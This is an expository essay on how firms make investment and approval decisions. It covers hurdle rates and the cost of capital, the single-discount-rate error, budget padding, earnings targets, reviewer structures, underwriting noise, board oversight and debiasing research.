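The finance economist John Graham has surveyed chief financial officers for more than two decades. Gormsen and Huber report his 2022 finding that 80 percent of large firms use a discount rate to calculate net present values, and the same share use one as a minimum return. Top executives usually set the rate, and managers throughout the firm apply it. Most firms also say they use just one rate, based on a typical project, as Graham and Campbell Harvey found in 2001. So the typical large firm has the rule that prevents the $3 mistake.

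The textbook rule is to set the rate equal to the firm's cost of capital, the return investors could get elsewhere for the same risk. It is an average of what lenders charge, after tax, and what shareholders expect, weighted by how much of the firm each group finances. A project that earns more than this makes the owners richer than they would be if the firm returned the money to them.

To find out what firms do, Gormsen and Huber used the calls that managers of listed companies hold with investors and analysts, usually every quarter. Over two and a half years, a team of research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021. They recorded a hurdle rate only when a manager explicitly gave one as part of an investment rule. In early 2014, for example, managers at the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 or 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent.

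Intuit was typical. The average hurdle rate was 15.7 percent, while managers' own estimates of the cost of capital averaged 8.4 percent.

Part of this gap is an accounting effect, because many firms leave some overhead, such as the headquarters' cost of planning and running a new store, out of a project's cash flows and demand a higher return to make up for it. Among firms that clearly counted all overhead, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 percent, though only 15 percent of the recorded rates came from such firms. That average still leaves about three percentage points to explain.

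Hurdle rates also change slowly. When a firm's estimate of its cost of capital changed, its hurdle rate on average didn't change within two years. Over three to four years, it moved by 0.25 points for every one-point change. Gormsen and Huber say the two move close to one for one over periods longer than ten years, but a chart in NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, a summary of their work, shows hurdle rates moving by only about 0.6 points per point after 12 years or more. The gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital grew by about 2.5 points in the United States between 2002 and 2021, largely because the cost of capital fell and firms didn't lower their hurdle rates by as much.

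Firms look better in surveys. In *Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital* (2026), the Association for Financial Professionals reports that half of organizations adjust their hurdle rates in response to market volatility, geopolitics and regulation. Most use their calculated cost of capital as the hurdle, while others add a buffer for market uncertainty and the risk of carrying a project out badly. But a firm that occasionally adjusts its rate may still adjust it by much less than its cost of capital has changed. In Graham's survey of American firms, 41 percent said they had not changed their hurdle rate by a percentage point or more in ten years.

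A firm that never changes its hurdle rate can apply the same rule every time without making coherent decisions. Suppose it requires a 12 percent return and turns down a project that would return 10 percent. If its owners can earn 9 percent elsewhere at the same risk, this costs them $1 a year for every $100 the firm would have invested. If they can earn only 6 percent elsewhere, it costs them $4. A firm that says it works for its owners has then chosen 6 percent for them over 10, and under the same conditions it will do so again whenever it applies the rule to a similar project.

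On the calls, many managers defended stable rates as a way to keep investment prudent and stop executives from building empires. If they are right, a rigid hurdle rate is one of the second-best rules that Gibbons describes. But when the gap between a firm's hurdle rate and its cost of capital rose by one point, its investment rate over the next year fell by 0.8 points. Gormsen and Huber also found that firms with little market power had not raised their gaps much since 2002, while firms with more market power had let them grow. Their explanation is that a firm facing tough competition can't wait for projects that earn far more than its cost of capital.

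### Allowing for bad forecasts

A high hurdle may also be a sensible response to unreliable forecasts. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a boss deciding whether to replace a policy of known value with a new project. A staff member's evaluation of the project is unbiased but contains random error. If the project looks unusually good, it probably isn't quite that good, because favorable errors are one reason projects look good. The boss's best guess of its value should therefore lie between the estimate and the value of an average new project.

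If project values and errors both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution,

best guess = w × estimate + (1 − w) × average, with w = σ²/(σ² + s²),

where σ is the standard deviation of true project values and s is that of the errors. In one of Rasmusen's examples, the firm's existing policy is worth 100, the average new policy is worth 90, and both standard deviations are 15. The weight w is then one half. A proposal estimated at 104 has a best guess of 97, so the boss should reject it. Only a proposal estimated above 110 is worth adopting. If the errors had a standard deviation of 5, an estimate above about 101 would be enough.

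Different hurdles for different divisions can be coherent if some divisions forecast better than others. In the two-hurdle example, the 15 percent division may have been right to refuse its project if its forecasts are so erratic that a forecast of $112 really means about $107. Rasmusen also cites Ross, who found in interviews at twelve manufacturers that the hurdle was close to the cost of capital for large projects but higher for small ones. Managers presumably study small projects less carefully, so the higher hurdle might also be a reasonable allowance for error.

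Raising the discount rate is a clumsy way to make the allowance, however, because it penalizes distant cash flows far more than early ones. Suppose cash flows always turn out to be 90 percent of what managers forecast, and capital costs 8 percent. A $100 project that pays after one year must return $108 to break even, so the forecast must be $120, a return of 20 percent. One that pays only after ten years must return $216, so the forecast must be $240, a return of about 9 percent a year. If the firm demands 20 percent a year from both, it treats the first correctly but requires a forecast of $619 for the second. It would do better to cut every forecast by a tenth and discount at 8 percent. The same problem arises when a firm uses a higher rate to cover overhead.

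### One rate for unequal risks

Using one discount rate for two divisions that differ in risk causes contradictions instead of preventing them. Suppose a company owns supermarkets and an oil exploration business. Investors demand a return of 6 percent from supermarkets and 12 percent from oil exploration, but the company uses 9 percent for both. It sells a supermarket asset expected to pay $108 in a year for $100, because it values the asset at $99.08, while the market value is $101.89. It then spends the $100 on an oil asset expected to pay $110 in a year, which it values at $100.92, while the market value is $98.21. The company has the same amount of cash as before, but its assets are worth about $3.70 less, and whoever arranged the trades has gained that amount.

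This is a contradiction only if the company cares about risk in roughly the way investors do. A private owner who doesn't mind risk could use 9 percent throughout and be coherent. But if managers of a listed company say they want to maximize its market value, they contradict that goal when they ignore how the market prices risk.

Krüger, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *The WACC Fallacy* (WACC stands for weighted average cost of capital), tested whether companies make this mistake. They studied American companies that operated in more than one industry between 1987 and 2007, and called each company's largest division by sales its core. They measured each industry's risk by its beta, which is how strongly its value moves with the whole stock market. If a company judges its smaller divisions by the core's cost of capital, it will invest too much in those riskier than the core and too little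 in those that are safer.

The divisions' investment followed this pattern. A division whose beta exceeded the core's by 0.35, a typical difference, invested about 0.6 percentage points more of its assets each year, roughly a tenth of the average investment rate. The effect was about twice as large in fast-growing industries as in slow-growing ones, which makes sense because more of a growing project's value lies in the future, where the discount rate matters most.

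Krüger and colleagues also found that a small division invested less when the core industry's beta was higher, holding the division's own beta fixed. Beta is a poor predictor of share returns, so it may not give the right discount rate. But whatever the right measure of risk is, a trucking division's investment shouldn't depend on how risky toy making is just because its parent mainly makes toys. The two could be connected if the trucks carried the toys, but the effect was no stronger in divisions that bought from or sold to the core.

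Companies made the mistake less often when it would have cost them more. The effect was weaker in divisions nearly as large as the core, in companies whose divisions differed widely in risk, and where the chief executive owned more than 1 percent of the company. It was strongest before 1997, perhaps because later managers had more training in finance. These patterns fit Krüger and colleagues' view that managers use a simple rule until it becomes too expensive. They also consider whether a powerful core division imposes its own high discount rate on safer divisions to keep money for itself. This explanation has some support because the effect was statistically clear only when the core was the riskier business, but the estimates for the two cases were too similar to rule out an equal effect in both.

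Acquisitions give an idea of the cost. A buyer in a safe industry that applies its own low discount rate to a target in a riskier industry will tend to pay too much. Among 6,366 acquisitions across industries, the buyer's shares did about 0.85 percent worse over the week around the announcement when the buyer's industry was the safer one. The difference was about $16 million per deal, or 8 percent of the average price. In 627 deals between listed companies, it was 9 percent of the average price. As in Malmendier and Tate's study of overconfident buyers, the share prices reflect what investors expected from the deals, but here the suspected error comes from the company's own procedure.

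### The 23 executives

A common rate can't help with projects that nobody proposes. Enterprise Garage, a business blog, retells a story from the behavioral economist Richard Thaler's book *Misbehaving*. Thaler met the chief executive of a print media company and 23 executives who each ran a separate division. He asked the 23 whether they would accept an investment with an even chance of making $2 million or losing $1 million, and only three said they would. In an Outlook Business interview, *Overconfidence Is Extremely Costly*, Thaler puts the number at three of 22. He adds that he then asked the chief executive what he wanted, and he said he would like all of them to invest.

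The arithmetic favors the chief executive. Each investment gains half a million dollars on average, so 23 of them gain $11.5 million. The company loses money overall only if seven or fewer succeed, since seven successes bring in $14 million and sixteen failures cost $16 million. If the outcomes are independent, the probability of this is

[C(23,0) + C(23,1) + … + C(23,7)] / 2²³ = 390,656 / 8,388,608,

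or about 4.7 percent, where C(23,k) is the number of ways to pick which k investments succeed. With only the three volunteers, the average gain is $1.5 million and the company loses money if all three fail, which happens 12.5 percent of the time. Taken together, the 20 refusals made the company poorer on average and more likely to lose money.

This reasoning depends heavily on the investments being independent. If every division relied on print advertising, one slump could sink most of the investments together. If they all succeeded or failed together, the company would have an even chance of losing $23 million, and the chief executive might want fewer divisions to invest. Somebody at headquarters has to judge how closely the risks are connected, because no division head can see this alone.

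In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management researcher Dan Lovallo attributed such behavior to a general tendency to treat each decision as unique. In their account, people fear each possible loss too much because they overlook how gains and losses tend to even out over the many risks they will take. They also forecast too optimistically because they rely on the details of the current plan and ignore how similar plans have turned out. The two errors partly offset each other, since an executive who is too afraid of losses may still approve a project if he underestimates the chance of a loss. A firm that corrects its managers' optimism but not their excessive fear of loss could therefore reject even more good projects.

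The executives may also have understood the risk. If a division head would lose her job over a $1 million loss but earn only a modest bonus for a $2 million gain, she is right to refuse the project. Her preferences are then coherent, and so are the chief executive's, but the divisions take fewer risks than the chief executive wants for the company as a whole. A net present value formula won't fix this, because she can choose not to propose the project. The chief executive has to change what happens to managers whose good bets fail, or make such decisions for all the divisions together.

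### Equal shares

Headquarters can also err by dividing a fixed sum of money too evenly among business units. In 2011 David Bardolet, Craig Fox and Dan Lovallo reported signs of this tendency in company records. In their experiments, experienced managers leaned toward equal shares, so the money a business received depended on how the company had been divided into units.

It is incoherent for a business's budget to depend on how the company groups its businesses into divisions. Suppose a company splits $60 million equally among four businesses, so each gets $15 million. If it merges two of them into one division and again splits the money equally, each of the three divisions gets $20 million. The merged businesses now share $20 million instead of $30 million, though their prospects are the same. A common hurdle rate should prevent this, because money would go to whichever businesses had projects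 that met it. In practice, headquarters may set each division's share first and let the division choose projects to fit.

Equal shares can be reasonable when headquarters knows little about which division has better prospects, and they avoid arguments. Other research on conglomerates is mixed. Krüger and colleagues cite several studies in which conglomerates' investment responded too little to growth opportunities. They also cite work by Maksimovic and Phillips, who found that investment followed differences in productivity, as it would if conglomerates allocated money well.

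### What the books add

Accounts record a firm's past decisions, and the record remains when employees leave. A purchasing manager who starts in June can look up what her predecessor paid in March, and an auditor can check what both of them paid.

People's memories are much less reliable, and they change to suit the outcome. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Debiasing the corporation*, Thaler describes a chief executive who approves a risky product and, when a competitor beats it years later, remembers never having liked the idea. If bosses judge decisions this way, managers learn to avoid good risks, which may be part of what happened at the print media company. Thaler advises his students to get the goals and assumptions behind a big decision in writing, so that everyone can later tell a bad decision from bad luck. He also advises keeping a record of forecasts, since people who can see their old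 ones tend to become more modest. But the finance chiefs whom Boutros and colleagues followed hardly improved after their forecasts missed, so a record may help little unless somebody confronts the forecaster with it.

In double-entry bookkeeping, an accountant enters every transaction at least twice, once for what the firm received and once for what it gave up, and the two sides must match. Budgets impose a similar check on plans. If the sales department plans to sell 1,200 fans a week and the plant plans to make 1,000, the finance department can't produce a cash forecast until someone settles the difference. The firms Cyert and March described could live with conflicting goals by attending to them one at a time, but a budget makes managers look at several of them together.

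Finally, accounts let people see losses they didn't cause, though not always quickly. The fan company sold its surplus fans to the wholesaler and bought them back when it ran short. These trades show how a money pump looks in a ledger. Suppose each fan costs $70 to make.

| | Cash | Stock, at cost | Recorded profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 500 fans at $90 | +$45,000 | −$35,000 | +$10,000 |
| Buys 500 fans at $105 | −$52,500 | +$52,500 | $0 |
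| Total | −$7,500 | +$17,500 | +$10,000 |

The company has the same fans and $7,500 less cash, but its books record a profit of $10,000. The loss is hidden in the value of the stock, because the books now value each fan at $105 instead of the $70 it cost to make. The loss shows up when the company sells the fans at $120 each and makes $7,500, instead of the $25,000 it would have made on the original fans. With the earlier $10,000, its total profit is $17,500, still $7,500 less than if it had kept the original fans. By then a different manager may be in charge and may blame the poor margin on the market.

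Someone who compares the number of fans with the cash account would notice the pump at once. Neither division's books look odd on their own, but an accountant who combines them will find that the firm sold a claim to a dealer for $98 and bought it back for $103. Firms therefore catch such losses only if someone compares records across departments and checks quantities as well as profit.

Other contradictions leave no entry in the ledger. When the 15 percent division refuses the $112 project, or 20 executives turn down a good bet, no money changes hands, so there is nothing to reconcile. The ledger also omits the reasons for a transaction, so its figures are the same whether the company bought back its fans because of an unexpected heat wave or because it had cut production too far. If a company's divisions plan on different oil prices, the ledger can't reveal the inconsistency until the price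 is known. It also leaves out whatever nobody has priced, such as a slightly higher chance of an accident, and the options the firm refused, which Thornley's policy depends on. Those options are recorded in minutes and rejected proposals, which firms keep less carefully than invoices.

### Padding the budget

Managers supply the numbers that all of these tools depend on, and they know how the numbers will be used. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey by Pruitt and Gitman of financial officers in very large American companies. Eighty percent of them thought the revenue forecasts in investment proposals were too high. Of these, 37 percent thought the exaggeration was intentional and 36 percent blamed inexperience. Most respondents also agreed that the people who evaluate forecasts assume optimism and adjust for it, as the fan company's finance director did.

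A manager who wants money for a project is tempted to exaggerate what it will earn, but if her bonus depends on beating a sales budget, she is also tempted to understate what she can sell. She may do both in the same month. Headquarters then has two forecasts from the same division that can't both be true, and may base its investment on one and its production on the other.

The economist Michael Jensen made the best-known attack on this system in two articles, *Corporate Budgeting Is Broken—Let's Fix It* in 2001 and *Paying People to Lie* in 2003. In a typical scheme, a manager gets no bonus below some fraction of the target, a lump sum on reaching it, and nothing more above a cap. Jensen argued that this pays managers to lie when they negotiate the target and then to move sales and costs between periods to hit it. He described a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines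 from England to a warehouse in the Netherlands so they could count the sales before the quarter ended. Finishing the machines there cost so much that the company's total profit fell.

A bonus tied to a year-end sales target in effect gives the firm two sets of preferences, one before the deadline and one after. Suppose a division is $1 million short of its target in December and offers customers 10 percent off to place their January orders early. The firm has paid $100,000 to receive the same orders a few weeks sooner, a gain worth less than $10,000 at a 10 percent annual cost of capital. In January it refuses discounts again. Regular customers will notice and hold back their orders each autumn to get the discount, so they can use the firm as a money pump every year, even if they don't think of it that way.

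Jensen proposed paying managers the same bonus for each extra dollar of profit, regardless of the budget target. A manager then gains nothing by moving a sale from January to December and has less reason to lie about what she expects next year. But her pay also depends more on luck, because it falls in every bad year, even when nobody could have done better. She can still exaggerate a project's prospects to get it funded, since that incentive doesn't come from the target.

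### Meeting the earnings forecast

Listed companies have a similar problem with their owners. Investors watch whether earnings per share meet analysts' forecasts, and a small miss may send the share price down sharply. In 2005 Graham, Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal published a survey of 401 financial executives. Eighty percent said they would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. Fifty-five percent said they would delay a new project even if this sacrificed a little value, and 78 percent would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother.

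The questions were hypothetical, but people seldom exaggerate their willingness to waste their employer's money. The executives also said they would rather change real decisions than adjust the accounts in ways the rules allow. Auditors and regulators examine accounting choices closely, but they can't easily object when a firm postpones a roof repair. Stricter accounting may therefore shift some of the distortion from firms' accounts to their operating decisions.

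In 2016 Heitor Almeida, Vyacheslav Fos and Mathias Kronlund found the same behavior in company records. They compared firms that were about to narrowly miss the earnings forecast with firms that were about to narrowly beat it. The first group was much more likely to buy back its own shares, which raises earnings per share by reducing the number of shares. These firms then reduced employment and investment. Because the two groups were nearly identical beforehand, the difference is hard to explain by their prospects.

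For some firms in some quarters, a small sacrifice to meet the forecast can be coherent, because missing it would make investors doubt the firm and raise its borrowing costs. The sacrifice is harder to justify to owners as a group, who would rather have the repaired roof than a figure that becomes less informative the harder managers work to produce it. The trade-off also changes abruptly at an arbitrary number. A firm one cent short of the forecast will give up a project it would have kept had it been one cent ahead.

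### Whether formal budgeting improves results

If these procedures make firms more coherent, firms that adopted them should have done better. Researchers looked for this effect while the methods were still spreading. In 1973 Thomas Klammer found no consistent relation between performance and the use of sophisticated capital budgeting. In 1985 Susan Haka, Lawrence Gordon and George Pinches compared firms that had adopted methods such as net present value with similar firms that hadn't, and found no lasting improvement in the adopters' share performance.

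This is disappointing, but such studies would detect only a large effect. Share prices move for many reasons, and they should rise when investors first expect better decisions, which may be before the firm formally adopts a new method. Some firms may also adopt new methods because they are struggling, and a firm that reports using net present value may calculate it only after the chief executive has chosen the project. Nearly all large firms now use a discount rate, so there are few firms without one to compare them with.

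Newer evidence suggests that managers do apply their hurdle rates. Gormsen and Huber found 211 cases in which managers gave both a hurdle rate and the return on an actual project. Firms with hurdle rates one percentage point higher reported returns about 1.26 points higher. This doesn't show that high hurdle rates make firms richer, because a firm that accepts only its most lucrative projects will have a high average return but may forgo a lot of profit by rejecting others.

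Krüger and colleagues give a more direct reason to think that skill matters. They cite Custodio and Metzger, who found that companies run by chief executives with financial expertise were less likely to use one discount rate for businesses of unequal risk. Every company had the same formula available, but these chief executives were more likely to know when to use a different number in it.

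## How review and approval filter errors

If a chief executive picks the wrong discount rate, somebody else in the firm may notice before it does any damage, but a person managing her own savings usually has nobody to check her. In McKinsey's *What I learned from Daniel Kahneman*, a consultant recalls asking Kahneman, who had spent his career documenting how badly individuals judge, whether there was any hope for organizations if people don't behave rationally. Kahneman said he was "much more optimistic about organizations than individuals", because organizations can put systems in place to help them.

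People can't easily correct a bias they don't notice. An overconfident finance chief doesn't feel overconfident, so she sees no reason to widen her forecast range. A colleague may see the problem, and a rule can require the finance chief to widen the range even if she disagrees. But the colleague has biases too, and somebody has to write and enforce the rule.

### Cognitive repairs

In 1998 the researchers Chip Heath, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman collected examples of such systems, which they called cognitive repairs. These are practices an organization uses to make up for flaws in how its members think. *Not Beyond Repair*, Chicago Booth's summary of their article, opens with a skeptic asking how people got to the moon if they are so stupid. The researchers answer that it was NASA that got there, which no individual could have done.

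One remedy comes from Toyota, where workers learned to ask "why?" five times before settling on the cause of a problem. Suppose a machine stops because a fuse has blown. The fuse blew because a bearing had too little lubrication, which happened because a pump was failing. Someone who stopped at the first answer would replace the fuse, and it would soon blow again. The managers Cyert and March describe make this mistake when they look for solutions close to the symptom.

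At the tire maker Bridgestone, up to a dozen people from different parts of a factory gather for a few hours to watch others work. In one four-hour session, they listed 63 potential dangers with a new machine. Motorola used teams from several departments to evaluate new products, and barred anyone who had served on the team for a similar product. This let the new members reach their own view before the veterans reviewed their work.

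Heath, Larrick and Klayman expected repairs to work best if they are simple, fit one kind of work, involve people dealing with one another, and come from the employees themselves. A trader can easily remember the Wall Street warning "Don't confuse brains and a bull market", because a rising market reminds him of it. To find out how much of his profit was luck, he would need a statistical comparison. But he may never make one, and if head office ordered him to, he might take the order as criticism from people who don't understand his job.

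These are predictions, based on psychology and on examples that mostly come from successful companies. Other firms may have asked "why?" five times and still only replaced the fuse. The figure of 63 dangers is hard to interpret without knowing how many one experienced inspector would have found. Balarezo, Foss and Nielsen (2024) later extended the idea to learning by groups and whole organizations, but their argument is also theoretical.

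Most of these repairs also improve accuracy more directly than they improve coherence. Factory staff who find a faulty pump learn more about their machines, but the factory may still spend far more than another plant to avoid the same hour of downtime.

### One signature or two

The most common check on a decision in a firm is a second person's approval. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of arranging reviewers who make mistakes. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it. In what they call a polyarchy, any reviewer can approve a project alone, so another reviewer may still approve a project that one has rejected.

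Suppose two reviewers each approve a certain kind of project with probability p, independently of each other. If both must approve, the project passes with probability p². If one approval is enough, the project fails only when both reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)².

The table shows the results if each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones. The last column assumes 50 good proposals that would each gain $1 million and 50 bad ones that would each lose $1 million.

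| | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Average total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | $25 million |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 64% | 9% | $27.5 million |
| Two reviewers, either can approve | 96% | 51% | $22.5 million |

Requiring two signatures stops most of the bad projects that a single reviewer would let through, but it also stops more of the good ones. It is the most profitable rule when bad projects lose enough money, but the least profitable if each loses only $500,000. In that case, the firm gains $35.25 million if either reviewer can approve a project, $32.5 million with one reviewer and $29.75 million if both must approve.

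The choice between the two rules depends on the projects on which the reviewers disagree. They split on 32 percent of good projects (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) and 42 percent of bad ones (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). If half of all proposals are good, a project with a split vote has a 43 percent chance of being good (32/74). It is worth approving only if a good project gains at least 1.31 times what a bad one loses.

A firm can therefore contradict itself by requiring different numbers of signatures in different divisions. Suppose one division requires two signatures, so after a split vote it rejects a project that would gain $1.5 million if good and lose $1 million if bad. Another division requires only one, so after a split vote it accepts a project that would gain $1.1 million if good and lose $1 million if bad. On average, the first project would have gained about $81,000, and the second would lose about $92,000.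 The firm would have done better to accept the first and reject the second, even though both divisions followed their rules.

Extra signatures also don't always make a firm more predictable. Suppose a firm puts the same good project through its process twice, with new reviewers each time. With one reviewer per round, the two decisions would match 68 percent of the time, but requiring two signatures lowers this to 54 percent. For a bad project, the second signature raises the chance of a match from 58 percent to 84 percent.

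A third reviewer can reduce both kinds of error. If two of three must approve, the firm accepts 90 percent of good projects and 22 percent of bad ones, though it has to pay another person and wait longer. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, explains how to set the rule for a committee of any size. The firm should require the smallest number of approvals at which it expects a project to make money. The better the proposals it receives, the fewer approvals it should require. A firm that keeps the same rule when the quality of its proposals changes is regular, but it will sometimes turn down projects it should expect to be profitable.

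### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

These results depend on the reviewers making mistakes independently. If the second reviewer always agrees with the first, the firm pays a second salary but still approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones under either rule, the same as with one reviewer.

Most pairs of reviewers make partly correlated decisions. If each reviewer approves a bad project with probability p, and the correlation between their decisions is ρ, both approve it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, 19.5 percent of bad projects pass a two-signature requirement, compared with 9 percent when the reviewers decide independently.

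Reviewers at the same firm have often read the same forecast and learned the same methods, and they often want to please the same boss. Most of the finance chiefs whom Boutros and colleagues followed were too sure of their forecasts, so a second finance chief might do little to correct the first. Copies of one AI model reviewing each other's work have the same problem. An engineer who knows less about finance might catch more errors than a second finance chief, because she is likely to make different mistakes.

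Reviewers can also lose their independence by talking. Sah warns that people who communicate may contaminate one another's judgments. But the students who discussed the Linda problem made fewer errors, because someone who saw the right answer could explain it. A firm can get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion if reviewers write down their opinions before they meet, much as Motorola's new teams reached a view before the veterans reviewed it.

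### A test on mutual funds

The model is hard to test because firms seldom keep good records of the projects they turned down. Mutual funds, which invest pooled money from many people, are an exception. American funds must regularly report what they own, so researchers can see which stocks a fund bought and which it passed over.

Csaszar (2012), in *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance*, studied 609 funds that made 153,457 purchases between late 2004 and early 2007. According to the analysts' descriptions he read, 324 funds each had a single manager, 233 were run by teams that decided unanimously, and 52 had several managers who each bought stocks on their own.

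For each fund, Csaszar listed every stock it had held over seven quarters as one it might have bought, then compared its purchases with 100,000 random selections from that list. A fund made a large error of commission if the stocks it bought lost a lot of money, and a large error of omission if the stocks it didn't buy gained a lot.

The funds differed as the model predicts. Those with independent managers bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 for the unanimous teams. They also bought more losers and missed fewer winners. On a scale where zero is random selection and higher scores mean larger errors, they scored 0.28 for commission and −0.28 for omission. The unanimous teams scored 0.10 and −0.12, and single managers fell in between.

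These differences remained after Csaszar controlled for the funds' size, risk and investment style, but they were small. Structure and all the other factors together explained less than 3 percent of the variation in either error. The two errors also canceled out, so none of the three structures did better overall than random selection. A fund that misses a $1 gain falls as far behind as one that takes a $1 loss, so investors had no reason to prefer one structure over another.

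Funds choose their own structures, so the structure may not have caused the difference. A fund that preferred volatile stocks would buy bigger losers and miss fewer big winners however its managers made decisions, and Csaszar's control for the fund's overall risk may not fully remove this effect. His only descriptions of the funds' structures dated from December 2007, after the purchases, though funds rarely change their structure. When a description named several managers but didn't explain how they worked together, he assumed they decided unanimously.

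A fund's structure affected what it bought but had no significant effect on what it sold. Managers told Csaszar that they deliberate over purchases but sell semiautomatically, for example when a stock falls to a preset price. This makes the model's explanation more plausible, because the number of people who must agree should matter only when people are deciding.

### Forty reviews

In organizations other than investment funds, one type of error usually does more harm than the other. A bank may lose everything it lends on a bad loan but earns only the interest on a good one, so it has reason to require several approvals. A research laboratory loses far less by backing a failed experiment than it could by ignoring a major discovery.

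Csaszar cites a report that new product proposals at Procter & Gamble often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. IBM once let any department veto any project in the company. Even if each of 40 independent reviews passed a good product 98 percent of the time, only 45 percent of good products would pass all of them.

Sah suspects that long chains do the most harm to unfamiliar ideas, because reviewers have few past cases to compare them with and experts struggle to explain them to one another. When photocopying became possible, almost every major office equipment company except Xerox failed to see a market for it. Two economics journals initially rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing options, though one later accepted it. The paper became a foundation of modern finance. Such stories are easy to collect because people remember the good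 ideas that reviewers rejected and forget the thousands of bad ones. Still, they show why it helps to have more than one company or journal to apply to.

*Behavioral Strategy and the Strategic Decision Architecture of the Firm*, the introduction to a special issue of *California Management Review*, describes how several levels of approval tend to reduce favoritism toward familiar people and projects, but many levels can make a firm more risk-averse than any of its members. This is another reason a company might turn down the kind of bets Thaler offered the 23 executives. Even if every division head wanted to invest, a long chain of approvals could stop most of the proposals.

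### Two underwriters and one risk

Approval rules help only if a decision goes to more than one person. Firms leave thousands of decisions to whichever employee is available, and these employees may disagree widely. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe how they measured noise, the unwanted scatter between judgments of the same case, at a large insurance company.

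The company's executives wrote realistic descriptions of risks that customers might want to insure. Underwriters, the employees who set prices, each priced several of these cases independently. For every pair of underwriters who had priced the same case, the researchers divided the difference between their prices by the average of the two. Prices of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, gave a difference of 55 percent.

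The executives had expected differences of around 10 percent, but the median difference within a pair was 55 percent. For employees who estimated the cost of claims, the median was 43 percent. One senior executive guessed that noise in underwriting cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because some policies were priced too low and others so high that customers left.

This is unusually direct evidence of incoherence, because a company contradicts itself when its price depends on who picks up the file, whatever the correct price is. Kahneman and his coauthors conclude that people usually differ less from their own judgment on another day than from their colleagues' judgments, so a single underwriter would probably have been more consistent than the company. On this kind of decision, the firm seems less coherent than the people who work for it.

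The exercise covered one company, and the underwriters worked alone from written cases, though in practice they might have asked a colleague about a difficult one. But one experienced underwriter told the authors she had discussed most cases with her supervisor when she was new, and had largely stopped once people regarded her as an expert.

Ordinary review might not have revealed the problem anyway, because it catches decisions that look wrong by themselves, and contradictions appear only when someone compares decisions. A supervisor who sees a price of $9,500 asks whether it is reasonable, and it may well be. A price of $16,700 for the same risk might have looked reasonable too, but she never sees both because the customer needs only one.

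The insurer could have several underwriters price each case independently and use the average. If their errors are independent, averaging n prices divides the standard deviation by √n, so using four underwriters would halve it. This is expensive for routine policies and does not remove any error that all four share. Shared pricing guidelines cost less, but if the guidelines leave out flood damage, every underwriter will charge the same wrong price.

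### Boards and overconfident chief executives

A firm's board must usually approve its biggest decisions. If boards filter out errors, an overconfident chief executive should do less damage when the directors are independent of him.

In 2015 Suman Banerjee, Mark Humphery-Jenner and Vikram Nanda tested this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the United States passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Around the same time, new stock exchange rules required most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Banerjee and his colleagues identified overconfident chief executives mainly by how long they held their stock options, as Malmendier and Tate had done.

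After the reforms, overconfident chief executives invested less, took less risk and paid out more in dividends. Their acquisitions turned out better, and their companies became more profitable and more valuable. These changes did not appear at companies whose boards already met the new requirements. Both groups lived through the same stock market crash and scandals, so these events can't explain the difference unless they affected one group more.

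They may have, because the companies that had to change their boards had earlier chosen to have few independent directors. They may also have had the boldest plans, and so would have had to cut back most after the crash whoever sat on the board. The law also made chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts and required better internal controls. Companies with less independent boards may have had weaker controls, so some of the improvement might have come from better accounts.

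The results of the acquisitions are more convincing evidence of better decisions than lower investment alone, which could also come from a board being too cautious.

Adam Kolasinski and Xu Li found in 2013 that strong, independent boards helped overconfident chief executives avoid bad acquisitions. They also found that chief executives made better acquisitions after losing money on their own trades in the company's stock. But a domineering chief executive may get the weak board he wants, so his character could explain both the weak board and the bad acquisitions. Chief executives also tend to lose money on these trades when the company is doing badly and has less to spend on acquisitions, so they may have made better acquisitions without learning anything from their losses.

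Together, these studies strengthen the case that boards stop some of their chief executives' mistakes. They can't show how many, because a deal the board prevents leaves no record. They are also about accuracy rather than coherence. A board that restrains an overconfident chief executive makes the firm's beliefs more realistic, but doesn't necessarily make its decisions more consistent with one another.

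### What experiments have tested

Experiments avoid these problems because the researcher decides who gets which treatment. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024) reviewed 100 experiments on reducing bias, from 62 articles published between 1986 and 2022. In 32 of these experiments, researchers used training, warnings or feedback to try to change how people think, which Fasolo and her colleagues call debiasing. In another 62, researchers changed how the choice was set up, for example by switching the default option. The other six used both approaches.

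Some of the successes concern problems that firms have:

- People who learned to avoid the sunk cost error with money also made it less often with time, and the reverse. Training of this kind might have helped the firms in Guenzel's study of acquisitions.
- Managers who had to consider reasons against their first impression gave performance ratings that depended less on an irrelevant starting number.
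- A warning about the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in sales cause larger and larger swings in orders along a supply chain, improved decisions about restocking. The fan company could have used one.
- Recruiters who compared job candidates side by side showed less gender bias than those who judged them one at a time.

The last result supports the idea that reviewers need to see decisions together. For example, an insurer could show each underwriter the prices that colleagues have set for similar risks.

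However, experiments have hardly tested these methods as part of a firm's decision process. Only two of the 100 experiments involved groups. Half were in laboratories, and only five of the 32 debiasing experiments were in the field. Not all the field experiments were about company decisions. Fasolo and colleagues considered only journals with above-average influence, and journals tend to publish experiments that worked, so the methods probably look more reliable in the review than they are.

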